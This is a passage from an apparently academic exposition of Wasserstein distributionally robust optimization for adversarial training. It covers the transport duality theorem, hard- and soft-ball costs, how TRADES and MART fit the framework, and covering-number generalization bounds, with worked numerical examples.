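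Because this cost also penalizes moves inside the ball, it is not a soft ball in Birrell and Shen's sense with the same δ. If the inputs are bounded, it can still satisfy their conditions on the cost, with their δ set to zero and all of φ treated as the penalty.

| Cost | What the adversary may do | Role of δ | Role of r | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Move any input, within an average cost | None | Sets the whole neighbourhood | Sinha and colleagues, with λ fixed instead of r |
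| Hard ball | Move every input by up to δ | Sets the whole neighbourhood | None | PGD training, TRADES, MART |
| Soft ball | Move every input by up to δ for free, and farther at a penalty | Free distance | Average penalty | Relaxed versions of the hard-ball methods |
| Cost of Bui and colleagues | Move any input, at a price that rises faster outside the ball | Where the price steepens | Average cost, set equal to δ | Unified Wasserstein versions of PGD training, TRADES and MART |

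### Transport duality

The dual formula behind the proof of Azizian and colleagues replaces the search over infinitely many distributions with a separate search around each sample and a minimization over one number, λ. In Birrell and Shen's version, for every r > 0,

$$\sup_{Q:\,C(P,Q)\le r}E_Q[L]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\big\{\lambda r+E_P[L^\lambda]\big\},\qquad L^\lambda(z)=\sup_{\tilde z}\{L(\tilde z)-\lambda c(z,\tilde z)\}.$$

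The theorem has three conditions:

- The samples lie in a complete separable metric space, such as a closed subset of ordinary d-dimensional space together with a finite set of labels.
- The loss is measurable and bounded below.
- The cost is between zero and infinity, is zero for leaving a sample where it is, and is lower semicontinuous, which means that it cannot jump upwards in the limit.

The hard-ball cost satisfies the last condition because it is zero for a move of exactly δ. If it were zero only for moves shorter than δ, it would be infinite at δ itself, and the condition would fail.

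Earlier versions of the theorem required stronger assumptions. Sinha and colleagues stated it for continuous losses and finite, continuous costs, and treated the infinite cost of changing a label as an extension. Bui and colleagues started from a theorem that required finite costs, so they had to prove a new version for their hard-ball cost. Their proof assumes that the loss is bounded above. Birrell and Shen's version requires neither finite costs nor a loss bounded above, and it covers every cost in the table. It also holds for any reference distribution, so it applies to both the population P and the sample Pₙ.

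Half of the proof takes one line. For any plan that moves z to z̃ at an average cost of at most r, and for any λ > 0,

$$E[L(\tilde z)]=E[L(\tilde z)-\lambda c(z,\tilde z)]+\lambda E[c(z,\tilde z)]\le E_P[L^\lambda]+\lambda r.$$

Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the robust loss. To see why the best λ gives equality, let v(r) be the robust loss as a function of the budget r. This function is concave, because an adversary who mixes two plans half and half gets the average of their losses for the average of their costs. At any r > 0 it therefore has a tangent line, with slope λ, that lies on or above it everywhere. The line's intercept is the largest value of v(r′) − λr′ over all budgets r′. This is the most that an adversary with no budget limit could achieve if λ times the transport cost were subtracted from the loss. Without a limit the adversary can treat each sample separately,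 so this amount is E_P[L^λ]. If the slope is zero, small positive values of λ give bounds arbitrarily close to the robust loss.

The formula can fail at r = 0. Suppose all the data sit at 0 and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. With a power cost and no budget, the adversary cannot move anything, so the robust loss is 0. The dual formula gives 1, because for any fixed λ, points close enough to 0 have loss 1 and a transport penalty arbitrarily close to 0.

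The optimal multiplier λ is also the rate at which the robust loss grows as the budget increases. The point z̃ that attains the supremum in the transformed loss is the adversarial sample for z. An attack such as PGD searches for it by gradient ascent, and the penalty λc keeps it near z in place of a fixed boundary. Samples affect each other only through the shared λ. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) describes λ as a weight on the transport cost tied to the neighbourhood's size, and adds a second scalar to the dual when the adversary may also reweight samples.

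Under the hard-ball cost, the transformed loss is the highest loss within δ of the input for every λ > 0. Only the term λr still depends on λ, and it vanishes as λ falls to zero, leaving the objective of Mądry and colleagues. The infimum runs over λ > 0 because at λ = 0 the penalty for leaving the ball would be zero times infinity, and reading that product as zero would let the adversary move the input anywhere.

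### A worked example

Take the loss |x|, a single sample at 0, and a soft ball with δ = 0.1 and ψ(t) = t². The adversary moves the sample to 0.1 for free and then chooses an excess t, so the transformed loss is

$$L^\lambda(0)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{0.1+t-\lambda t^2\}=0.1+\frac1{4\lambda},$$

with the maximum at t = 1/(2λ). The dual problem is to minimize

$$\lambda r+0.1+\frac1{4\lambda}.$$

Setting the derivative r − 1/(4λ²) to zero gives λ = 1/(2√r). Both terms that contain λ then equal √r/2, so the robust value is 0.1 + √r.

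With r = 0.0025, the best multiplier is 10, the excess is 0.05 and the robust value is 0.15. A direct calculation gives the same value. The adversary may spread the sample over several places, but the average squared excess can be at most r, so the average excess can be at most √r = 0.05. The best plan moves the whole sample to 0.15.

Other multipliers give valid but looser bounds. For example, λ = 5 and λ = 20 both give 0.1625. λ = 10 can also be used to estimate the effect of a slightly larger budget. Raising r from 0.0025 to 0.0026 should add about 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001, and the exact increase is 0.00099.

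The robust value changes considerably with the transport cost. A hard ball with the same δ gives 0.1 for every budget. The squared distance with no free ball gives √r = 0.05. Adding a linear term to the penalty, so that ψ(t) = t² + t, limits the adversary's excess to about 0.0025 and lowers the robust value to 0.1025.

### How TRADES and MART fit

TRADES trains a classifier to give similar predictions for an input and its attacked version. In the notation of Birrell and Ebrahimi, with w for the weight on the second term, its loss is

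$$\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y)+w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x)\,\|\,h_\theta(\tilde x)\big),$$

where h_θ gives the predicted class probabilities and CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. This doesn't immediately fit the DRO problem, whose loss may depend only on the moved sample, because the formula also contains the clean input x.

The remedy is to store the clean input twice. The sample becomes (x, (x, y)), where the pair (x, y) replaces the label. The adversary cannot change labels, so it can change only the first copy, and the loss can compare that copy with the second. Bui and colleagues introduced the construction as triples (x, x, y) with an infinite cost for changing the second copy. Birrell and Shen use it to include TRADES and MART in their framework. The construction fits their theorem without reweighting, which accepts any kind of label. It does not fit their theorem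 with reweighting, which requires a finite set of labels, because the new label contains a continuous image.

MART multiplies the KL term by one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct class on the clean input, so inputs that the model misclassifies or is unsure about count more. The match with DRO is looser here because the original method chooses adversarial inputs that maximize the ordinary cross-entropy but trains on a different loss. Bui and colleagues change the attack so that the adversary maximizes the training loss itself. They also evaluate the classification term on the clean input, while Birrell and Ebrahimi evaluate it on the attacked one. A guarantee for either version applies to that version's loss with an adversary who maximizes it, and not exactly to the original MART.

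### Learning λ or fixing it

To train for a chosen budget r, one has to minimize over λ as well as over the model. Bui and colleagues alternate three steps on each batch of data:

1. Starting from a random point near each input, they take gradient steps that raise the loss and then steps that lower λ times the cost. They do not project the result back onto the ball.
2. They update the multiplier by λ ← λ − η(r − average cost), where η is a step size. The bracket is the derivative of the dual objective, so λ falls when the adversary has spent less than the budget and rises when it has spent more.
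3. They update the model by gradient descent on the adversarial samples.

The result may not satisfy the budget exactly. At the end of one training run with δ = r = 0.031, 77.9% of the pixel changes were larger than δ, though none exceeded it by more than 10%. The largest change per image averaged 0.034. If the cost measures distance by the largest pixel change, as their attacks do, the average cost exceeded the budget and the training adversary lay outside the nominal neighbourhood.

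Sinha and colleagues instead fix λ and minimize the average transformed loss, which makes the inner problem easier. If the loss is smooth and λ is large enough to outweigh its curvature, L(z̃) − λc(z, z̃) has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. This held for 98% of the training data in their MNIST experiment. The argument fails for ReLU networks, for which finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, and for small λ, which corresponds to strong attacks.

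The drawback is that the trainer no longer chooses the budget. The adversary spends

$$\hat r(\theta)=E_{P_n}\big[c(z,z^*_\theta)\big],$$

where z*_θ is the adversarial sample for z, and this amount depends on the model. Sinha and colleagues say openly that they give up a prescribed level of robustness. What they prove is an upper bound: with high probability, for all models, budgets and multipliers at once,

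$$F_r(\theta)\le\lambda r+E_{P_n}[L_\theta^\lambda]+\text{error},$$

where the error is of order 1/√n for a fixed λ and a fixed model class. For a given model and λ, the bound is tightest at r = r̂(θ). It certifies the trained model against a budget that one learns after training, but it does not compare that model with the best one for a budget chosen in advance.

Quoting a fixed-r guarantee for a model trained with fixed λ is therefore a mistake, even if λ looks right. In the earlier example, with the sample at 0 and the soft ball with δ = 0.1 and ψ(t) = t², suppose model A has loss |x| and model B has a constant loss of 0.14. At r = 0.0025, A's robust loss is 0.15, so B is better. With λ fixed at 10, A's transformed loss is 0.1 + 1/40 = 0.125 and B's is 0.14, so training selects A. This happens even though 10 is the best multiplier for A at this budget. For B, the dual objective is λr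 + 0.14, which is lowest as λ approaches zero, because moving the sample never raises B's loss. A common λ therefore compares the models under adversaries with different budgets, 0.0025 for A and zero for B.

### Mistakes with units and labels

With a squared-distance cost, a radius ϱ corresponds to a budget r = ϱ², and the two are easy to confuse. A radius of 0.05 is a budget of only 0.0025, and using 0.05 for r in the worked example would give 0.1 + √0.05 ≈ 0.32 instead of 0.15. To compare their method with attacks of a fixed length, Sinha and colleagues set the square of that length equal to the budget their own adversary used. A soft ball has no single radius, so its δ, ψ and r all have to be stated.

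Inconsistent notation across papers adds to the confusion. Sinha and colleagues write ρ for the budget and γ for the multiplier. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), δ is the radius of the Wasserstein ball, not a free distance. Bui and colleagues write ε for both the ball size and the budget.

Leaving out the infinite cost of changing a label is a worse mistake, because a cost that depends only on the inputs lets the adversary relabel every sample at zero transport cost. With two classes, at least one label has a predicted probability of ½ or less at each input, so the robust cross-entropy is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A model that ignores the input and always assigns each class probability ½ attains this bound, so it is optimal against such an adversary.

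## Proving the bound when samples are only moved

By the dual formula, a model's robust loss F_r(θ) is the infimum over λ > 0 of λr + E_P[L_θ^λ], and F_{n,r}(θ) is the same infimum with Pₙ in place of P.

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved this formula for arbitrary transport costs, given a measurability condition, and Birrell and Shen start from it. The charge λr for the adversary's budget is the same in both expressions. Two infima can differ by no more than the largest difference between the expressions inside them, so

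$$|F_r(\theta)-F_{n,r}(\theta)|\le\sup_{\lambda>0}\big|E_P[L_\theta^\lambda]-E_{P_n}[L_\theta^\lambda]\big|.$$

The budget no longer appears, so it remains to bound the difference between the sample average of a transformed loss and its population average. The bound must hold for the worst model and multiplier, even when they are chosen after seeing the sample. The concentration inequality for classes of functions gives such a bound once the covering numbers of the transformed losses are known.

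λ can be any positive number, and no finite grid covers an unbounded range. One solution is to limit λ. If losses lie between 0 and β, any λ above β/r makes the term λr larger than every possible robust loss, so excluding these values doesn't change the infimum. Lee and Raginsky similarly cap λ at sϱ^(−(p−1)) for a p-Wasserstein ball of radius ϱ and losses with slope at most s. For p > 1, both caps grow as the neighbourhood shrinks, and they make the error bound depend on its size again. Birrell and Shen leave λ unrestricted and prove that its exact value has little effect once it is large.

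### The assumptions and their uses

The proof needs one new object, the convex conjugate of the penalty ψ:

$$\psi^*(v)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{vt-\psi(t)\}.$$

If the loss rises by v per unit of distance, ψ*(v) is the most an adversary can gain, net of the penalty, by moving a sample outside the δ-ball.

| Assumption | Use in the proof |
|---|---|
| The inputs form a convex set | A long move can stop at the edge of the δ-ball without leaving the input space |
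| The loss changes by at most s per unit of distance in the input, for every model and label | Limits the gain from leaving the ball |
| The cost is zero for moves up to δ, at least ψ(t − δ) for a longer move t, and infinite if the label changes | Ties the cost to the hard ball |
| The cost is at most M wherever it is finite | Limits how fast the transformed loss changes with λ |
| ψ*(v) is finite for every v > 0, and ψ*(v)/v tends to 0 as v does | Makes the influence of λ fade as λ grows |
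| Losses lie between 0 and β | Limits the effect of a single sample |
| The class of losses has finite covering numbers N(u), measured by the largest difference over all inputs and labels | Starting point for covering the transformed losses |

The samples must also be independent draws from P.

Requiring the input space to be convex excludes some natural choices. For example, images with 256 brightness levels per pixel form a finite set, which is not convex. The whole cube of pixel values from 0 to 1 is convex, but using it also gives the adversary the intermediate values.

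The cost can depend on more than distance, as long as moves within δ cost nothing and longer moves cost at least ψ of the excess over δ. For example, it could be twice as high for some inputs as for others.

The population adversary and the adversary who attacks the sample both leave labels fixed. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, impose the same restriction in their central limit theorems. With labels fixed, the proof requires almost no assumptions about them. They can be classes or real numbers, so the result covers both classification and regression.

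The limit M on the cost is more restrictive. A soft-ball penalty that is finite everywhere and has a finite conjugate grows without bound, so the cost stays below some M only if the inputs are bounded. Under the hard-ball cost, every permitted move has zero cost, so M is zero and the inputs may be unbounded.

The last part of the condition on ψ* means that moving a sample any distance outside the ball has a positive transport cost. If ψ were zero up to an excess of 0.05, then ψ*(v) would be at least 0.05v, and the ratio ψ*(v)/v could not tend to zero. Samples could then move a distance of δ + 0.05 at no cost, and restating the cost with a ball of that radius would fix the problem.

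### Large multipliers lead back to the hard ball

Write L_θ^δ(x, y) for the highest loss within distance δ of x, which is the transformed loss under the hard-ball cost. Lemma 3.3 of Birrell and Shen is the inequality

$$\sup_z\big|L_\theta^\lambda(z)-L_\theta^\delta(z)\big|\le\lambda\,\psi^*(s/\lambda).$$

For the proof, fix a sample (x, y). The transformed loss is at least L_θ^δ(x, y), because moves within the ball are free. To see how much larger it can be, suppose the adversary moves x to a point x̃ at distance δ + t, with t > 0. On the straight line from x to x̃ there is a point x′ at distance exactly δ, and convexity puts it in the input space. The loss at x′ is at most L_θ^δ(x, y), and the loss at x̃ is at most st higher than at x′. The adversary pays at least λψ(t) for the excess. The net gain over the hard ball is therefore at most

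$$\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-\lambda\psi(t)\}=\lambda\sup_{t\ge0}\{(s/\lambda)t-\psi(t)\}=\lambda\,\psi^*(s/\lambda).$$

With v = s/λ, the right-hand side equals s·ψ*(v)/v. As λ grows, v tends to zero, and ψ*(v)/v also tends to zero by assumption. The convergence is uniform over all samples and models, as a covering argument requires.

The inequality holds with equality, for example, when inputs lie between 0 and 1, the loss is x, the sample is at 0, the soft ball has δ = 0.1 and ψ(t) = t², and λ is about 0.56 or more. The transformed loss is then 0.1 + 1/(4λ), as in the earlier worked example, and the hard-ball loss is 0.1, so they differ by 1/(4λ). Since ψ*(v) = v²/4 and s = 1, the lemma gives the same value, λ · 1/(4λ²) = 1/(4λ).

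### A finite grid for the other multipliers

The next step is to cover all transformed losses, for every θ and every λ, to within a chosen accuracy. The accuracy has two parts, u₁ for the choice of model and u₂ for the choice of multiplier. Define the threshold

$$\lambda_*(u_2)=\inf\{\lambda>0:\lambda\,\psi^*(s/\lambda)\le u_2\},$$

beyond which the transformed loss is within u₂ of the hard-ball loss. The construction then goes as follows.

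1. Choose N(u₁) loss functions such that every loss in the class lies within u₁ of one of them. If two losses differ by at most u₁ everywhere, their transformed versions do too, whatever λ is, because the adversary faces the same costs in both cases.
2. For λ at or above the threshold, use the hard-ball version of the chosen loss. One function per model in the cover is enough for the entire unbounded range.
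3. For λ below the threshold, use a grid. Changing λ by some amount changes λc by at most M times that amount, so it changes the transformed loss by at most the same. Grid points spaced at most 2u₂/M apart leave every λ within u₂/M of one of them, and the resulting error is at most u₂.

The grid needs Mλ_*(u₂)/(2u₂) points, rounded up. If N_c denotes the covering number of the transformed losses, this gives Lemma 3.6 of Birrell and Shen:

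$$N_c(u_1+u_2)\le\left(\left\lceil\frac{M\lambda_*(u_2)}{2u_2}\right\rceil+1\right)N(u_1).$$

In the example with ψ(t) = t², the longest excess is 0.9, so M = 0.81. For u₂ = 0.01, the threshold is 1/(4 × 0.01) = 25, and the grid has 1,013 points. With the hard-ball version included, the covering number rises by a factor of at most 1,014. Only the logarithm of this factor, 6.9, enters the final bound. A parameter on which the loss depends with slope 1 can contribute a factor of about 1 + 2/0.01 = 201, whose logarithm is 5.3, so at this accuracy the adversary's multiplier adds about as much complexity as 1.3 such parameters.

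The product Mλ_* also does not depend on the units of the penalty, since doubling ψ doubles M and halves λ_*. This is expected because doubling both ψ and r leaves the neighbourhood unchanged.

### From covering numbers to probabilities

Let Φ be the largest amount by which the population average of any transformed loss exceeds its sample average. Three standard steps bound Φ. Chen and Shin (2022) go through all three in *Lecture 14*, a set of course notes on high-dimensional probability.

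**Symmetrization** brings in the Rademacher complexity. Imagine a second independent sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ. The population average of g is the expected average over this second sample, and moving the expectation outside the supremum can only raise the result, so

$$E[\Phi]\le E\Big[\sup_g\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g(z_i')-g(z_i)\big)\Big].$$

Swapping zᵢ and z′ᵢ reverses the sign of the i-th term but doesn't change the distribution of the two samples, so multiplying each term by a random sign σᵢ doesn't change the expectation. Splitting the supremum into one part for each sample then gives two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor 2.

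**Chaining** bounds the Rademacher complexity by the Dudley integral. Cover the class at radii that halve each time, and approximate every function g by a chain of functions, one from each cover. The two ends of a link lie within 2^(−k) and 2 · 2^(−k) of g, so they differ by at most 3 · 2^(−k). The signed average of that difference over n samples has a scale of at most 3 · 2^(−k)/√n. There are at most N_c(2^(−k))² such links, and the expected maximum of m such averages is at most √(2 log m) times their scale. The links at this radius therefore contribute at most

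$$\frac{6\cdot2^{-k}}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\log N_c(2^{-k})}.$$

Summing over k gives at most 12/√n times the integral of √log N_c. For functions on the unit interval with slope at most 1, Chen and Shin obtain the rate 1/√n by using covers at all radii, while a single cover at the best fixed radius gives only n^(−1/3).

McDiarmid's inequality then controls how far Φ exceeds its mean. Leaving a sample in place has zero transport cost, so the transformed loss is at least the original loss, and it cannot exceed the largest possible loss. It therefore lies between 0 and β, and replacing one sample changes Φ by at most β/n.

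### The bound on optimal values

These steps prove Theorem 3.8 of Birrell and Shen. For every sample size n, every ε > 0 and every budget r > 0,

$$P^n\Big(\pm\big(\inf_\theta F_r(\theta)-\inf_\theta F_{n,r}(\theta)\big)\ge2D_n+\varepsilon\Big)\le\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{\beta^2}\Big),$$

where

$$D_n=\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\beta\sqrt{\log\left[\left(\left\lceil\frac{M\lambda_*(h_2(u))}{2h_2(u)}\right\rceil+1\right)N(h_1(u))\right]}\,du.$$

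Here h₁(u) and h₂(u) are positive and add up to u. They divide the accuracy at each scale between the model and the multiplier, and one may choose them to make D_n small. The ± means that the inequality holds for each direction separately. Doubling the right-hand side gives a bound that covers both directions at once.

The proof gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem states. Since Φ covers all models, the same bound applies to F_r(θ) − F_{n,r}(θ) for every θ simultaneously, so it also limits how much any model's training loss understates its population robust loss.

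Bounding how far the empirical optimum can exceed the population optimum does not require the complexity term. We can choose a model and a multiplier whose expected objective is arbitrarily close to the population optimum. Because this choice does not depend on the sample, the empirical objective is the average of one fixed function, and it exceeds its expectation by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²/β²). The empirical optimum is no higher than this average, so it rarely exceeds the population optimum by much, although it can easily fall below it.

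The losses θx, with inputs x and slopes θ between 0 and 1, illustrate the size of the bound at n = 50,000. Under a hard ball, D_n is 0.029, the value calculated earlier for the same class without an adversary. With 95% confidence, the robust training loss understates the population robust loss by less than 2 × 0.029 + 0.0055 ≈ 0.063 for all slopes at once. With the soft ball δ = 0.1 and ψ(t) = t², and the accuracy divided equally, the integral is about 1.64 and D_n is about 0.088, so the bound rises to 0.18. If the inputs are uniform, the actual gap is typically about 0.001.

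The bound is useful only if the integral is finite. It is finite for classes with finitely many parameters on which the loss depends smoothly enough, but not for very rich classes. For example, for the class of all functions with slope at most 1 on a d-dimensional cube, log N(u) grows like u^(−d), so the integral diverges for d ≥ 2. Birrell and Shen note that one can then start the integral at a positive lower limit, which adds an error term proportional to that limit.

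### The bound on excess robust risk

Theorem 3.10 is about the trained model itself. Nobody minimizes the robust training loss of a neural network exactly, so the theorem allows for an optimization error. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − p_opt, training returns a model θₙ with

$$F_{n,r}(\theta_n)\le\inf_\theta F_{n,r}(\theta)+\varepsilon_{\rm opt}.$$

Then, for every n, ε > 0 and r > 0,

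$$P^n\Big(F_r(\theta_n)\ge\inf_\theta F_r(\theta)+4D_n+\varepsilon_{\rm opt}+\varepsilon\Big)\le\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\beta^2}\Big)+p_{\rm opt}.$$

To prove this, Birrell and Shen split the excess robust risk into three parts: the amount by which the trained model's population robust loss exceeds its empirical robust loss, the optimization error, and the amount by which the empirical optimum exceeds the population optimum. They bound the first and third parts by uniform deviations over all transformed losses, and each deviation has a mean of at most 2D_n. The sum of the two deviations can change by 2β/n when one sample changes, twice as much as before, so the exponent is four times smaller. For β = 1, n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, ignoring p_opt, the deviation term is 0.011 instead of 0.0055.

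The theorem's complexity term can be reduced from 4D_n to 2D_n. The first part needs a uniform bound because the trained model depends on the sample. The third part does not. As in the argument for the optimal values, we can compare the empirical optimum with one fixed, nearly optimal model and multiplier, and the function they define has zero expected deviation. The mean of the sum is therefore at most 2D_n, and the sum still changes by at most 2β/n when one sample changes.

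The theorem takes ε_opt as given. A low training loss under PGD does not show that ε_opt is small, because ε_opt is defined in terms of the exact robust loss.

### What each penalty adds

How many grid points the multiplier needs depends on how the penalty behaves just outside the ball. Birrell and Shen work out four cases.

| Penalty ψ(t) | Threshold λ_*(u₂) | Grid points as u₂ shrinks |
|---|---|---|
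| Power, atᵠ with q > 1 | $\frac1a\left(\frac sq\right)^q(q-1)^{q-1}u_2^{-(q-1)}$ | Order u₂^(−q) |
| Power plus linear, atᵠ + bt | At most s/b | Order 1/u₂ |
| Exponential, a(e^(qt) − 1) | At most s/(aq) | Order 1/u₂ |
| Hard ball, infinite for t > 0 | 0 | None |

For a pure power, the conjugate is

$$\psi^*(v)=a(q-1)\Big(\frac{v}{aq}\Big)^{q/(q-1)}.$$

It is positive for every v > 0, so the transformed loss may stay above the hard-ball loss at every finite λ. Higher accuracy therefore requires covering larger values of λ, and for q > 1 the threshold grows as u₂ shrinks. The number of grid points is this threshold divided by u₂, so it is of order u₂^(−q). Since k parameters typically contribute a factor of order u^(−k), Birrell and Shen describe the multiplier's contribution as effectively q-dimensional.

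With a linear term or an exponential penalty, the conjugate is zero for v up to the penalty's initial slope, which is b or aq respectively. The transformed loss therefore exactly equals the hard-ball loss once λ reaches s/b or s/(aq), so λ can stay in a fixed bounded interval however high the accuracy.

Under the hard-ball cost, the conjugate is zero everywhere and the threshold is zero. The bound then has the same complexity term as the bound for ordinary training on the same class of losses, because replacing each loss with its worst value over each δ-ball never increases the distance between two losses.

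### Explicit formulas for the complexity term

To evaluate the integral, Birrell and Shen assume that the parameters θ form the unit ball of a k-dimensional space and that the loss changes by at most s_Θ per unit of distance in θ. The covering number then satisfies

$$N(u)\le(1+2s_\Theta/u)^k.$$

They put a share γ of the accuracy into the model and 1 − γ into the multiplier, replace log(1 + A) by the larger number A, and choose the best γ. For a power penalty the result is

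$$D_n\le\frac{24\beta}{\sqrt n}\left(\sqrt{qB}+\sqrt{\frac{2ks_\Theta}{\beta}}\right),\qquad B=1+\frac{M(s/q)^q(q-1)^{q-1}}{2a\beta^q}.$$

For a power plus a linear term it is

$$D_n\le\frac{24\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1+\left(\sqrt{\frac{Ms}{2b\beta}}+\sqrt{\frac{2ks_\Theta}{\beta}}\right)^2}.$$

The exponential penalty has the same formula with aq in place of b. For the hard ball,

$$D_n\le24\sqrt{\frac{2s_\Theta\beta k}{n}}.$$

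All four contain the term √(2ks_Θ/β) from the model's parameters. The term from the multiplier does not depend on k, so it matters less as models get larger. With inputs between 0 and 1, δ = 0.1, q = 2 and all other constants except M equal to 1, the power penalty raises the bound on D_n, compared with the hard ball, by 105% for one parameter, 10% for 100 parameters and 1% for 10,000. With the linear term added, the increases are 80%, 7% and 0.7%. This supports Birrell and Shen's conclusion that robust training does not weaken the statistical bound much, except for a pure power with very large q.

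The formulas are convenient, but replacing log(1 + A) by A makes the bound much looser when A is large. For the hard ball with β = s_Θ = 1, evaluating the integral numerically gives D_n ≤ 16√(k/n), and the closed formula gives 34√(k/n). If s_Θ is 100, the integral gives 30√(k/n) and the formula 339√(k/n). The integral grows only as √(log s_Θ), compared with √s_Θ for the formula.

For the exponential penalty, the closed formula can become useless. With a = 0.01 and q = 100, as in the earlier example, the penalty for an excess of 0.1 is 220. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.1, the largest excess is 0.9, which gives a penalty of M ≈ 1.2 × 10³⁷. With s = β = 1 and n = 50,000, the formula then gives D_n ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷, although no loss exceeds 1. In the integral, M appears inside a logarithm and increases that logarithm by about 85. With s_Θ = 1, this is about as much as 45 additional parameters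 would add. The integral is therefore the better way to compute a number, at least for steep penalties. Another option is to make the penalty infinite beyond an excess of 0.1, which lowers M to 220 but gives the adversary fewer options.

### The 1-Wasserstein case

The assumptions are meant to include p-Wasserstein costs on the inputs, which correspond to δ = 0 and ψ(t) = tᵖ. Every movement is then penalized, and the hard-ball loss equals the original loss. For p > 1, ψ is the power penalty with a = 1 and q = p. On an input space of diameter D, the largest cost is M = Dᵖ.

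For p = 1, however, the penalty ψ(t) = t fails the condition on the conjugate as written:

$$\psi^*(v)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{(v-1)t\}=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }v\le1,\\\infty&\text{if }v>1.\end{cases}$$

If the loss rises faster than the penalty, the adversary in the formula can gain without limit by moving samples farther. ψ* behaves well near v = 0 but is not finite for every v.

The repair is to use the fact that the inputs are bounded, which the limit M already requires here. On a space of diameter D no move is longer than D, so one can set

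$$\psi(t)=\begin{cases}t&\text{if }t\le D,\\\infty&\text{if }t>D.\end{cases}$$

This leaves the cost of every possible move unchanged, and therefore also the neighbourhood and the robust loss. It only changes the description of the penalty at distances that do not occur. The conjugate becomes

$$\psi^*(v)=D\max\{v-1,0\},$$

which is finite for every v and zero for v ≤ 1. The difference between the transformed and the original loss is then at most D·max{s − λ, 0}, so the threshold λ_* is at most s. Moving an input gains at most s and costs λ per unit of distance, so it cannot pay once λ ≥ s. The grid has order 1/u₂ points, and the formula for a power plus a linear term applies with b = 1 and M = D.

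The same device works for any penalty on a bounded input space, because a supremum over moves of length at most D is at most vD. This makes ψ* finite, so only the behaviour near v = 0 remains to be checked. The relaxed cost of Bui and colleagues satisfies the requirement there with δ = 0 in the theorem's notation. When their temperature τ is at most 1, the cost is at least the distance moved, so its threshold is also at most s. However, its maximum grows like 1/τ, so the grid in the proof grows without limit as τ shrinks and the cost approaches the hard ball, even though the hard ball itself needs no grid.

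## How the bound depends on the size of the neighbourhood

The attacks in adversarial training are small, often 8/255 per pixel, so it matters how an error bound behaves as the neighbourhood shrinks. Some published bounds for a fixed neighbourhood grow as the radius ϱ falls, others shrink, and Birrell and Shen's stays the same.

To put them in one notation, let s be the steepest slope of any loss, D the diameter of the sample space, β the largest loss, and

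$$J=\int_0^\beta\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du$$

the entropy integral of the original losses. Ordinary training and hard-ball training both have an excess risk of at most 48J/√n plus a deviation term. The other bounds add something for the neighbourhood.

### A range of multipliers that widens

For a p-Wasserstein ball of radius ϱ, the main theorem of Lee and Raginsky states that, with probability at least 1 − η,

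$$F_r(\theta_n)-\inf_\theta F_r(\theta)\le\frac{48J}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48\,sD^p}{\sqrt n\,\varrho^{p-1}}+3\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

The middle term comes from the cap on the multiplier λ. An adversary with budget ϱᵖ moves the samples by an average distance of at most ϱ, which raises the expected loss by at most sϱ. The dual objective at the best λ equals the robust loss, and the transformed loss is never below the original loss, so λϱᵖ ≤ sϱ and the best λ lies between 0 and s/ϱᵖ⁻¹. Changing λ by one unit changes the transformed loss by at most Dᵖ. The middle term is the length of the range for λ times Dᵖ times 48/√n, which equals 48sDᵖ/(ϱᵖ⁻¹√n).

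For p = 1, the multiplier λ ranges from 0 to s at every radius, so the bound does not depend on ϱ. For p > 1, the range widens as ϱ shrinks, and the bound tends to infinity even though the adversary can change the data less and less. The best λ itself also grows. With a loss of slope 1 and a squared-distance cost, it is 1/(2ϱ), or about 16 at ϱ = 8/255, because the first small part of the budget lets the adversary raise the loss by a large amount relative to the budget used.

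Lee and Raginsky also give a version that does not limit the slope of every loss. It asks for only one model whose loss at z is at most C₀ times the p-th power of the distance from z to some fixed point. The middle term becomes

$$\frac{24\,C_0(2D)^p}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\Big(\frac D\varrho\Big)^p\right),$$

which grows as ϱ shrinks even for p = 1. With C₀ = D = 1, n = 50,000 and ϱ = 8/255, it is about 7 for p = 1 and 437 for p = 2.

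Their example with two models, one of which has a large loss just outside the data, does not show that a bound for losses below a fixed β must get worse at small radii. If the height of that loss is chosen separately for each radius ϱ, the excess robust risk can grow like ϱ to the power −p²/(p+1) as the radius shrinks, while the Rademacher complexity on the original data does not change. But the height then grows like ϱ⁻ᵖ, so the excess risk falls as a share of the largest loss. The example is still a good reason to measure complexity away from the data, as J does.

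### Reducing the hard ball to p = 1

Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, used the p = 1 case to bound the loss under a hard-ball attack. A 1-Wasserstein ball contains every distribution that a hard-ball attacker with the same radius ϱ can reach, so its worst-case loss is at least as high. For that larger ball, with probability at least 1 − η and for every model,

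$$F_\varrho(\theta)-F_{n,\varrho}(\theta)\le\frac{48J}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12\sqrt\pi\,\Lambda D}{\sqrt n}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2n}},$$

where Λ is the length of the range that contains the best multipliers of all models on all possible samples.

Tu and colleagues criticize Lee and Raginsky's bound because it does not depend on the radius when p = 1, so its extra term remains even at ϱ = 0, where there is no adversary. In Tu and colleagues' own bound, Λ is at most β/ϱ, so the extra term becomes small for very large radii, and they report that it also vanishes at ϱ = 0. This is correct at exactly ϱ = 0, because every sufficiently large λ is then optimal and one can use the same λ for all models.

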